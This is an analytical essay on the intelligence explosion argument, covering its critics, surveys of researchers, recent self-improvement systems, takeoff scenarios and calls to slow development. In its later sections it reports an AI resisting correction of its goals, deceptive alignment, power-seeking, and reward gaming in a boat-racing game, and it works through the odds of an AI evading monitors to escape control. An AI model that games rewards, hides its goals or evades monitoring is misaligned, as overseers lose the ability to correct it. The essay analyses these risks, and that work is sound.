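Good's word "explosion" makes the loop easy to picture, since most people have heard of nuclear chain reactions and compound interest. These examples show that feedback can produce very rapid growth, but not how strong the feedback is in AI research. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This chain reaction was as easy to imagine as the one inside the bomb, but the physicists calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it released it.

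The comparison with a bomb also supports the near-limit claim less than it seems to, because an explosive chain reaction can stop with nearly all of its fuel unused. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than 2% of it underwent fission before the explosion blew the rest apart.

### What chimpanzees lack

Human beings prove that general intelligence is physically possible. This is an excellent reason to think that machines could reach the human level, but not that they could far exceed it, because people are the most intelligent example we have.

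The comparison with chimpanzees makes the argument seem more plausible. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same general plan, but only people have built cities and rockets. If a fairly modest change in the brain made so much difference once, another might too. Good's comparison between an ordinary baby and the baby Newton has a similar appeal.

The difference between chimpanzees and humans is real evidence that abilities can rise much faster than brain size, although accumulated culture accounts for much of it. How far this evidence applies beyond people depends on what caused the jump. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a contributor, rwallace, who explains that the chimpanzee brain was already highly developed but lacked symbolic intelligence, so our ancestors gained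 an enormous amount at once when they acquired it. On the same view, computers have always been good at handling symbols, so they do not lack this ability and cannot make the same gain by adding it.

The reply in the collection is that symbol processing can't have been the missing ability, because calculators are better at it than people but can't rule the world. That seems a fair answer about symbols, but if gaining some other ability explains the jump, we should expect a second jump only if people also lack something equally important, and nobody knows whether we do.

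### Questions that doubters find hard to answer

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later studied the brain, objected that a computer able to design faster computers would speed up progress only for a while, because computers can only get so big and fast. The reply in the LessWrong collection is that physical limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". To maintain the objection, a doubter then seems to need to identify a lower limit, and usually cannot.

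The upper limit on intelligence is unknown, so it may be high or low. Nobody knows the fastest time in which a human could run 100 metres either, but we do not conclude that somebody will run it in two seconds. It is reasonable to ask for an argument from someone who claims that the limit is just above human intelligence, but a person can doubt that machines will get close to the limit without claiming to know where it is.

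The breadth of the word "intelligence" also makes the argument easier to defend. If somebody predicted that machines would soon design a vaccine in an afternoon, talk any guard into opening any door and build a factory in a week, most listeners would want evidence for each prediction. If the speaker says only that the machines will be superintelligent, the word seems to imply all these abilities without the speaker having to defend any of them.

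Hawkins also objects that intelligence takes experience and training. The reply in the LessWrong collection is that intelligence "defined as optimization power" doesn't necessarily require learning from the external world. But this definition doesn't establish whether a machine could become good at achieving its goals without experience, which is what Hawkins doubted.

The economist Robin Hanson parodied this use of the word "intelligence" by describing a "betterness explosion". He argued that theories for improving abilities usually cover a narrow range of them and are rarely very general. The reply in the collection is that an AI would not need a single breakthrough that improved everything, because it could improve itself quickly in dozens or thousands of separate ways. This is possible, but it replaces one claim about intelligence with many claims about particular abilities, each of which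 could be false.

### High stakes

If an event could kill everybody, even a small probability of it matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives equals, in expected deaths, a certain loss of eight million. People who reason this way about AI may reasonably want precautions against an intelligence explosion even if they do not expect one.

The high stakes of an intelligence explosion are a reason to act, but they don't make the explosion any more likely. A family that insures its house has no more reason to expect a fire than the family next door. High stakes can still make the argument seem stronger, because people spend more time on it, hear it more often and find it irresponsible to dismiss.

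One comment on the LessWrong collection compares the case for urgent work on AI safety to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough for the expected value to favour paying. The comparison applies to people who justify acting on a tiny probability only by the size of the disaster, but not to those with evidence for a probability of several per cent, since people routinely prepare for dangers with that probability.

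### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, thought that AI optimists kept committing the first-step fallacy. They treated an early success as the start of a continuous path to the final goal, so that any improvement counted as progress towards it. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the fallacy. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

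In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program in his own field, machine translation, would be able to work out that "pen" in "the box was in the pen" means a child's playpen, because this takes knowledge of the sizes of boxes and pens. He was right to distrust the first steps, since the hand-written rules of his day never led to good general translation. But researchers later reached that goal by having machines learn from enormous amounts of text instead, and today's language models have no trouble with the sentence.

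Dreyfus also wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't justify this much stronger claim, because a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. His claim is also much less plausible now than when he made it.

A defender of Good can reply that in 1965 he assumed a machine that already surpasses everybody and considered what it would do, rather than extrapolating from early successes. Dreyfus's objection would then apply to predictions that somebody will build the machine, but not to the claim about what follows. This reply is a good defence of the intelligence explosion, but it doesn't help the near-limit claim, which extrapolates from the first few redesigns to the last one.

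Each machine in Good's loop is a better designer than the one before, whereas a hill-climber doesn't get better at climbing on the way up. The comparison with the hill leaves out this real difference between the loop and ordinary progress. But whether the loop gets close to the best possible design still depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to make.

First steps are sometimes good evidence of what will follow. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and in 1919 two pilots flew non-stop across the Atlantic. Anyone who predicted that crossing from the early flights would have been right, but those flights were no evidence that propeller planes would reach the Moon, however steadily the distances grew, because propellers need air.

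### Religion, science fiction and money

Some critics explain belief in an intelligence explosion by the needs it meets. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by roboticists and futurists resemble Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both groups of writers feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a new one to replace it soon and hope to live there in purified bodies, which the roboticists and futurists expect to be computers. Dreyfus likewise thought that religion and technology came together in the excitement about a coming singularity, and he suspected that the real attraction was escape from death.

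The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the comparison more bluntly in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Belief in superintelligence struck him as a religion for people who do not believe in God but expect to build something very like a god. Some of his objections were to the argument itself. For example, Australian soldiers tried to wipe out emus in 1932 and failed, despite being far more intelligent than the birds. He also objected to the believers, comparing them to people in robes who come to the door to announce the arrival of a UFO. He thought we would be right to turn such people away because of how they look from outside, even if they could answer every question.

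The idea has a long history in fiction. Awret traces it to stories such as John Campbell's *The Last Evolution* of 1932 and notes that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely, and cited domed cities and jet-pack commuting as futures that never arrived.

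El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of superintelligence distracts the public and regulators from the few companies that control most of the computing power. He adds that a speculative boom in AI investment has made the idea of superintelligence more prominent.

None of this refutes the argument, because an idea can come from a doubtful source and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single primeval atom. Some physicists were suspicious of the idea because it resembled the biblical creation. Most physicists came to accept a version of it after astronomers reported in 1965 that they had detected faint radiation left over from the early universe.

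Sociological explanations matter when somebody cites the number or confidence of believers as evidence. If many people would have believed in an intelligence explosion anyway, because they wanted to live for ever or to raise money, their agreement is weak evidence. The same is true of disbelief. Chalmers, whom Awret quotes, suggested that academics had resisted the idea because of its "highly speculative flavour", which isn't an argument against it.

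The people who take the argument seriously also look more credible to outsiders than they did when Cegłowski gave his talk. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its authors. Someone who judged them only by their credentials would probably hear them out. Their concern is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but the returns to AI research do not depend on who is worried about them, and some of these people work for companies that gain when investors expect rapid progress.

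### Experiments on growth and detail

Psychologists have found at least two biases that could affect how people judge the argument, and they push in opposite directions.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extend a rapidly growing series of numbers. The guesses were far too low, and it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. A quantity that triples every year, for example, grows about 59,000-fold in ten years, but a typical participant might have guessed less than 6,000. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their guesses.

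The tendency to underestimate exponential growth makes the argument less convincing. Someone who accepts that machines would double in ability every few months may still badly underestimate how capable they would be in five years. Advocates can therefore use the bias to explain some of the disbelief, but not to show that the growth will continue. The experiments tested whether people could extend a series correctly, and real processes often stop growing exponentially. If an epidemic of 1,000 cases kept doubling every three days, it would infect more people than there are on Earth within ten weeks, so extending the series correctly would give a badly wrong forecast.

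The second bias makes detailed stories seem too likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario was less likely because it required an invasion as well as a suspension of relations. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it supplied a cause for the suspension.

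Scenarios of an intelligence explosion, such as *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, often contain a lot of this kind of detail. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a later forecast from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An explosion in 2027 cannot be more likely than an explosion at some point, though detail does help show what a claim involves, and naming a year makes a forecast testable. Thorstad made a related complaint about Bostrom's examples of sudden progress. He accepted that a breakthrough in copying the human brain might make the next improvements easier, but saw no reason to think that they would stay easy for long.

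People also misjudge long chains of events. Maya Bar-Hillel tested this in 1973 by offering people a choice of bets. One was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, a 50% chance. The other was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their chance of success was only 48%. But most preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag with 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance of success.

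The near-limit claim resembles the run of seven reds, because every generation of machines has to succeed. If people judge it as they judge bets on marbles, they will find it too convincing. The claim that somebody will build a machine more intelligent than people resembles the last bet, because only one of many methods has to work, so people may find it less convincing than they should. None of these experiments concerned machine intelligence, so we can't use them to estimate how large either error is.

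### How AI researchers rate the argument

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the argument. In the version they read, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The researchers then rate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct".

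The table shows the results of the first survey, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), alongside those of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

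Opinion of the argument barely changed between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT came out in that time. Only 299 of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey received this question, so a result near 30% could easily be wrong by five points in either direction, and none of the changes is larger than three points. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median respondent that year also thought the argument had about an even chance of being correct.

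These figures can sound quite different depending on how the "about even" answers are counted. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites 53% of the 2023 respondents as a sign that scientists take the idea seriously. This total includes the 24% who chose "about even", a category that starts at a 41% likelihood. A sceptic could add the same 24% to the other side and report that 71% of researchers thought the argument no better than a toss-up.

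The wording makes the answers hard to interpret as forecasts. The statement is that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster, so somebody who thinks it probably won't may still find the argument broadly correct. It also assumes that AI systems already do nearly all the research. It doesn't cover where the process ends, so the ratings don't show what researchers think of the near-limit claim.

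Two other questions in the 2023 survey assumed that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the first, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. These medians were the same in 2016. The second question asked a different group about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. This question counts vastly cheaper machines as vastly better, so the 60% doesn't mean that most researchers expect vastly greater intelligence. The answers suggest that researchers think a large acceleration is likely in the long run but doubt that it would be sudden.

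AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer survey, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, reports that the date by which the researchers saw a 50% chance of machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. The two questions are similar, so the 56-year gap is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Portfolio reports no ratings of the explosion argument, and researchers who expect human-level machines sooner do not necessarily expect faster progress afterwards.

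People who answer the surveys may also differ from those who don't. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader of Grace's (2024) summary of the earlier results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, which would make the sample too alarmed. On the other hand, the later survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, according to its report, because these companies now publish less. Their researchers have seen the most automation of AI research, though they also have the most to gain from optimism about it.

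The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about self-improvement between 1 and 9 October 2026. It described this as AI systems helping to create better versions of themselves, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% (27 people) thought this already existed and 2.9% (three people) thought it never would. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of the same researchers thought superintelligence would take a technological breakthrough, so most did not expect present methods to be enough.

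### From thought experiment to partial observation

One objection in the LessWrong collection is that the argument has "too much theory, not enough empirical evidence". The reply largely concedes this, describing the existing evidence as old and incomplete and calling for more researchers to assess it. At the time, nobody could point to an AI system that had helped build a better one in any interesting way.

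Language models can now help make their successors faster to train. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models suggest changes to a program and automatic tests select the best results. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, the company's family of language models, and it found a way to make one of the basic operations in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

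In the same year, Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming system that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well in tests. Its score on real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that some of the changes made the system better at making further changes, but that such results do not show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The system's language model stayed the same throughout, so this was the kind of quick loop that Ord expects to run out of useful changes soon.

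El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had ever observed the phenomenon Good described. If this means sustained improvement without human help, neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine contradicts him. But his graphs are not good evidence that AI progress has no feedback from self-improvement. He calculated one curve of AI progress from the growth in computing power, using a known formula for how much performance it should bring. That curve could not have shown a contribution from self-improvement even if there had been one. Another graph shows smaller yearly gains on a test called MMLU, despite rising spending. Scores on that test cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

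The figures from AI companies in 2026 show AI doing a growing part of the work, though Cunningham and colleagues concluded that progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used data on recent progress to estimate whether it could. In the paper's model, AI speeds up AI research in two ways. More capable systems can do a larger share of the research tasks, and more efficient systems can do more research with the same computing power on the tasks AI already does. If the number of chips and human researchers is fixed, an explosion in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

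Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that efficiency is close to the threshold. The acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations run with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor in the model. The 49% is not the probability of a real-world explosion, since the model may be wrong and people may intervene. But better measurements could move the figure a long way towards 0% or 100%, whereas no measurement could have done the same for Good's 1965 paragraph.

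The evidence for the argument has improved unevenly. People have now seen machines help to design better machines, even without surpassing humans at everything, as Good's machine was supposed to. Researchers can estimate whether these gains will lead to further gains over the next few rounds, though the odds still look about even. There is almost no new evidence that the process would continue until it came close to the highest possible level. People who watch AI systems speed up AI research may well find that last claim more convincing than before, even though what they have seen mainly shows that machines can help with the early steps.

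## What the argument supports in debates about superintelligence

People use the intelligence explosion to argue that humans will lose control of AI, that one agent will dominate the world, that no safeguard can hold a superintelligence, and that the long-term future should be our main concern. These conclusions depend on very different versions of the argument, and only the conclusion about safeguards requires anything close to the near-limit claim.

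| Conclusion | Capability it requires | Speed it requires |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | Enough to stop people from correcting or replacing AI systems, which many systems of human ability might manage together | None in particular, though faster progress leaves less time to prevent it |
| One agent dominates the world | A large lead over every rival and every likely coalition of rivals | Fast enough that rivals can't catch up or copy the gains in time |
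| No safeguard can hold | Close to the best possible at every way of getting round a safeguard | None; speed alone isn't enough |
| The long-term future should take priority | Enough to end civilisation or fix its course permanently | None, though an early date makes the work more urgent |

### From a fast takeoff to one dominant agent

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* starts with the takeoff, the rise of a machine from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He thinks the takeoff will probably be either fast, lasting minutes, hours or days, or moderate, lasting months or years. He expects the leading AI project to be a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will have a superintelligence before any rival's takeoff begins. Bostrom thinks this could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources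 large enough for "complete world domination". The leader could then stop every rival project and become a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

A lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

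In Benthall's restatement of the argument, the advantage depends on how intelligent the winner is compared with other intelligent systems, so a system could win while still far below any physical limit. In the singleton scenario of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), an agent improves itself as if there were no upper limit, but only until it gains the advantage. A ceiling matters here mainly if it stops the leader before that point, because rivals then have time to reach the same level.

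It is much less clear how large a lead would be enough. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires the leader to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that AI systems only slightly less intelligent than the leader might be able to resist it, and that a decisive scientific breakthrough may not exist.

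The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom, who discusses this case, thinks a machine would be more likely than a government to use such an advantage, because it would have fewer scruples and fewer internal disagreements. But the United States had few bombs at first, so being the only country with nuclear weapons did not give it control of the world. If a machine's plan depended on new physical technology, the machine would also need time to test it. Luuk argues that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff of this kind must explain how the machine would complete the tests quickly and avoid delays at critical steps.

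Some writers treat a decisive advantage as a goal for governments. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, he expected AI to be able to do every remote job by about 2027 and to become vastly superhuman about a year later.

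*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes a race to superintelligence, asks how much intelligence a decisive strategic advantage would take and whether propaganda and persuasion might be enough. It suggests that a project might be much safer if it aimed at one specific strategic capability instead of building a superintelligence first and then looking for a use for it. If one such capability were enough, a country could gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion.

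### Whether the gains stay inside one project

Bostrom's path also requires the leader to keep its gains to itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI very quickly becoming far more capable.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to become much faster. Judging by past speed-ups, Hanson thought the economy might come to double every month, making it about 4,000 times as large after a year. But he expected many companies and countries to share in this growth, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single AI might leave all of them behind.

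Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors considering a company called UberTool. The company claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson thought investors would need a lot of evidence to believe this, and he saw no reason to find it more plausible when the tools are AI.

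Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

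Hanson also argued that going first had become less of an advantage over the course of history. He estimated that in Europe, Africa and Bali, only 20–50% of the population after the arrival of farming came from the invading farmers, and the rest came from locals who had learned to farm in time to survive. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution and became rich, but its share of the world's population fell from about 18% in 1500 to about 4%. He thought the advantage had shrunk because people had become better at copying one another and their economies had come to depend on each other.

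Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If tools account for 5% of a team's performance, making them 50% better raises its performance by only 2.5%. If they account for half, the same improvement adds 25%, which may be enough to help the team find the next improvement. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he could not improve the brain that had to think of it. A self-improving AI could improve the part of itself that does the thinking.

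The same reasoning explains why companies rarely get far ahead of the rest of the world. If a company makes only 1% of the progress it relies on and buys the rest, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires an AI that can itself do most of the work that outsiders do now.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson compared minds to cities. New York has many design faults, but few people would leave it for an empty city with a better street plan. He thought a mind likewise owes most of its ability to the many things it has gradually learned. Yudkowsky thought the design mattered far more, since a billion squirrels could not compete with one human. He also expected AI systems with different designs to have trouble exchanging what they had learned, because each would store it in its own form.

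AI has since developed in ways that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he thought emulations of human brains would probably succeed before hand-crafted AI. Instead, general learning methods applied to enormous amounts of text produced today's language models. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a good way of learning can replace much of the work of collecting knowledge by hand. But the gains have spread between companies, much as Hanson predicted. Several companies have built models of similar ability by much the same methods, and a company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model.

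AI companies' research advances may leak less in future. A company whose AI did most of its research could keep its best model for internal use and publish nothing, so rivals would have less to copy. It would still have to buy chips from the few manufacturers that can make them, and those manufacturers also supply its rivals.

### Slower takeoffs

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shares Hanson's doubts about a sudden jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

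The comparison between chimpanzees and humans seems to count against Christiano. He answered that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so this ability could appear quite suddenly once selection began to favour something close to it. AI developers, however, are always looking for useful abilities, so they would probably find and sell the earlier, weaker versions.

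Many people conclude from views like Christiano's that no project will gain a decisive advantage, because they expect others to be only slightly behind the leader and to form coalitions against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disagrees, arguing by analogy with historical cases. The example of two projects six months apart supports him. Both grew smoothly, but when capability doubled every month, the leader was still 64 times as capable as the other project.

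Coalitions can also take a long time to win. European states needed seven coalitions and 23 years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France. A gradual takeoff makes one dominant agent less likely but doesn't rule it out. It does less to weaken the argument that people could lose control, because they could lose it to many AI systems as well as to one.

### One chance to get the goals right

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that humanity may have only one chance, the "first critical try", to give a superintelligence the right goals. When a rocket explodes, engineers can normally find the faulty part and launch another. But an AI with the wrong goals has a reason to stop people from changing them, and once it is able to stop them, they can't try again.

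For this to happen, an AI must be strong enough to resist correction, but it need not be near any limit, and it could become that strong slowly. Speed matters because it determines how much people can learn beforehand from weaker systems. They would learn almost nothing if AI went from harmless to unstoppable in a week, but over ten years they could study many failures that do little damage.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes two AI failures. In one, developers rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles to collect points instead of winning the race. In the other, an AI learned to collect shields to protect itself from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

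Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, criticised the classic arguments in a 2020 interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He thought they relied too heavily on a sudden jump in ability. They also treated making an AI capable and giving it good goals as separate tasks, although engineers usually work on both together. An AI that pursues obviously wrong goals isn't useful, so engineers have a reason to correct it as they go. Garfinkel also doubted that we can infer much from the fact that most possible goals would be bad for us. Engineers build aircraft that fly, even though most ways of assembling an aircraft's parts would produce something that cannot.

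However, people may learn the wrong lesson from weaker systems. Bales and colleagues discuss deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears safe during development and becomes dangerous after its release. Developers might then see ten years of good behaviour and still fail on the first critical try. The likelihood of this depends on how AI systems acquire their goals and whether researchers can detect those goals, neither of which the growth equations describe.

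Yudkowsky's own remedy depends on one project getting far ahead. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using an AI with the right goals to halt all competing projects. Halting them would require an advantage almost as large as the one he fears a badly designed AI would have.

### Machines modelled as perfect reasoners

Some predictions about superintelligence rest on the unstated assumption that the machine would be omniscient or perfectly rational. Ord criticises this assumption, and the predictions may be wrong if the intelligence explosion stops short of the limits of intelligence.

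The prediction that no safeguard can hold is the most obvious example. Suppose an AI has to take 100 steps to escape its developers' control, and monitors have a separate chance of noticing each one. A perfect planner would never be noticed, if a perfect plan existed. An AI with a 99% chance of avoiding notice at each step would complete all 100 steps in about 37% of attempts. If that chance rose to 99.9%, it would succeed in about 90% of attempts. Monitoring might therefore stop an AI that is much better than any person at hiding its plans, but it would be far less reliable if the AI could try repeatedly or keep improving.

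Some safeguards would work even against a perfect reasoner. If two people encrypt a single message with a secret, random key as long as the message, every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of intelligence can work out from the encrypted text which one they sent. A superintelligence would have to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over, so the people who keep the key may be a much weaker safeguard than the encryption.

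The assumption of perfect rationality also affects predictions about goals. Some writers argue that an advanced AI would maximise expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. For example, if an AI would pay a dollar to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and another to swap C for A, a trader could take three dollars from it and leave it with A again. Bales and colleagues report that critics deny that avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility are so simply connected. The argument also assumes that the AI has removed its exploitable inconsistencies, which is more plausible for a machine at the limits of intelligence than for one that stalled slightly above the human level.

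If intelligence explosions can end at different levels, the first project to finish might be stuck with a worse design than a rival that started later, and the rival could overtake it. A decisive advantage would then be less secure than in Bostrom's scenario, unless the first project had already used that advantage to stop the rival.

If optimisation has limits, predictions that depend only on AI having a large advantage over people change much less than those that assume near-limitless optimisation. Today's best chess programs do not play perfectly, but no human can expect to win a match against them.

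### The danger of a tenfold speed-up

Ord does not conclude that self-improving AI would be safe if it never caused an explosion. If it made progress ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. In the two years a government might take to pass a law, technology would advance as much as it used to in twenty. A three-month safety test would span what used to be two and a half years of progress, and a company six months ahead of its rival would have the equivalent of a five-year lead.

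He gives several reasons why this would be dangerous:

- AI capabilities would probably advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.
- Each new model would be a larger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI.
- One AI with the wrong goals might corrupt all its successors.
- The gap between the leader and its rivals would grow, making it more likely that one of them wins outright.

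He mentions possible restrictions such as limits on how much capability may increase each month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. He also suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

A tenfold speed-up is still a large claim, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent it. But the speed-up doesn't require a returns ratio above 1, because a sudden, very large increase in research labour might speed up progress tenfold for a while even if every later doubling took longer than the one before. So evidence against a self-sustaining explosion is not enough to show that the next few years of AI research will be manageable.

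### Existential risk and the long-term future

Bales and colleagues treat the intelligence explosion as one part of a wider argument for catastrophic risk. AI systems may seek power because power helps to achieve a wide range of goals, and an intelligence explosion is one way they might become capable enough to get it. They might also get it through their numbers, since software is easy to copy and many capable systems could cooperate. People might also give AI systems power because the systems are useful, for example by letting them control military drones.

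Power-seeking could also lead to an intelligence explosion, because an AI that seeks power has a reason to improve itself. Bales and colleagues report an objection from Peter Salib, who doubts that such an AI would improve itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. It would then face the same problem that people face with AI. Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case about the explosion.

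A comment on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* argues that the problem of giving AI the right goals doesn't depend on an explosion. Human values could also lose their influence over the future slowly, for example if people used technology to change their own minds. On this view, an explosion makes the problem more urgent but isn't the reason to work on it.

Thorstad thinks much more depends on the explosion. He divides Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument for existential risk into three premises: self-improving AI will rapidly explode in intelligence, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and a wide range of goals would lead it to take power and resources from people. He argues that without the first premise, the other two no longer give the original reason for alarm. He concludes that estimates such as Ord's 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, or the philosopher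 William MacAskill's 3%, have no firm scientific basis to the extent that they rely on arguments like this one.

Thorstad's evidence counts against growth by many orders of magnitude, but much less against scenarios in which there are large numbers of human-level systems or people hand over power.

Thorstad extends his criticism to longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing we can do is often whatever is best for the very long-term future. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy we might eventually reach could support the equivalent of at least 10^58 human lives. He also thinks that a patient, united civilisation with no opponents could spread through much of the accessible universe with no more than our own intelligence. If so, the future could be enormously valuable even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, and any catastrophe that ended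 humanity would destroy that value.

Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion bear more on which risks longtermists should work on first than on whether the distant future matters. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If doubts about an explosion reduced the AI figure to 1 in 100, pandemics would become the larger risk. Critics would need similar objections to the other risks to undermine the longtermist case for preventing catastrophes in general, and Thorstad suggests that they look for them.

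### Calls to slow development in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

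Proposals to slow AI development make sense if AI is speeding up its own development, whether or not progress ever approaches the limits of intelligence. Slowing down directly addresses Ord's worry about a decade of progress each year, because it gives evaluators and governments more time. It does less to address the near-limit claim, because a slower process could still end at the same level.

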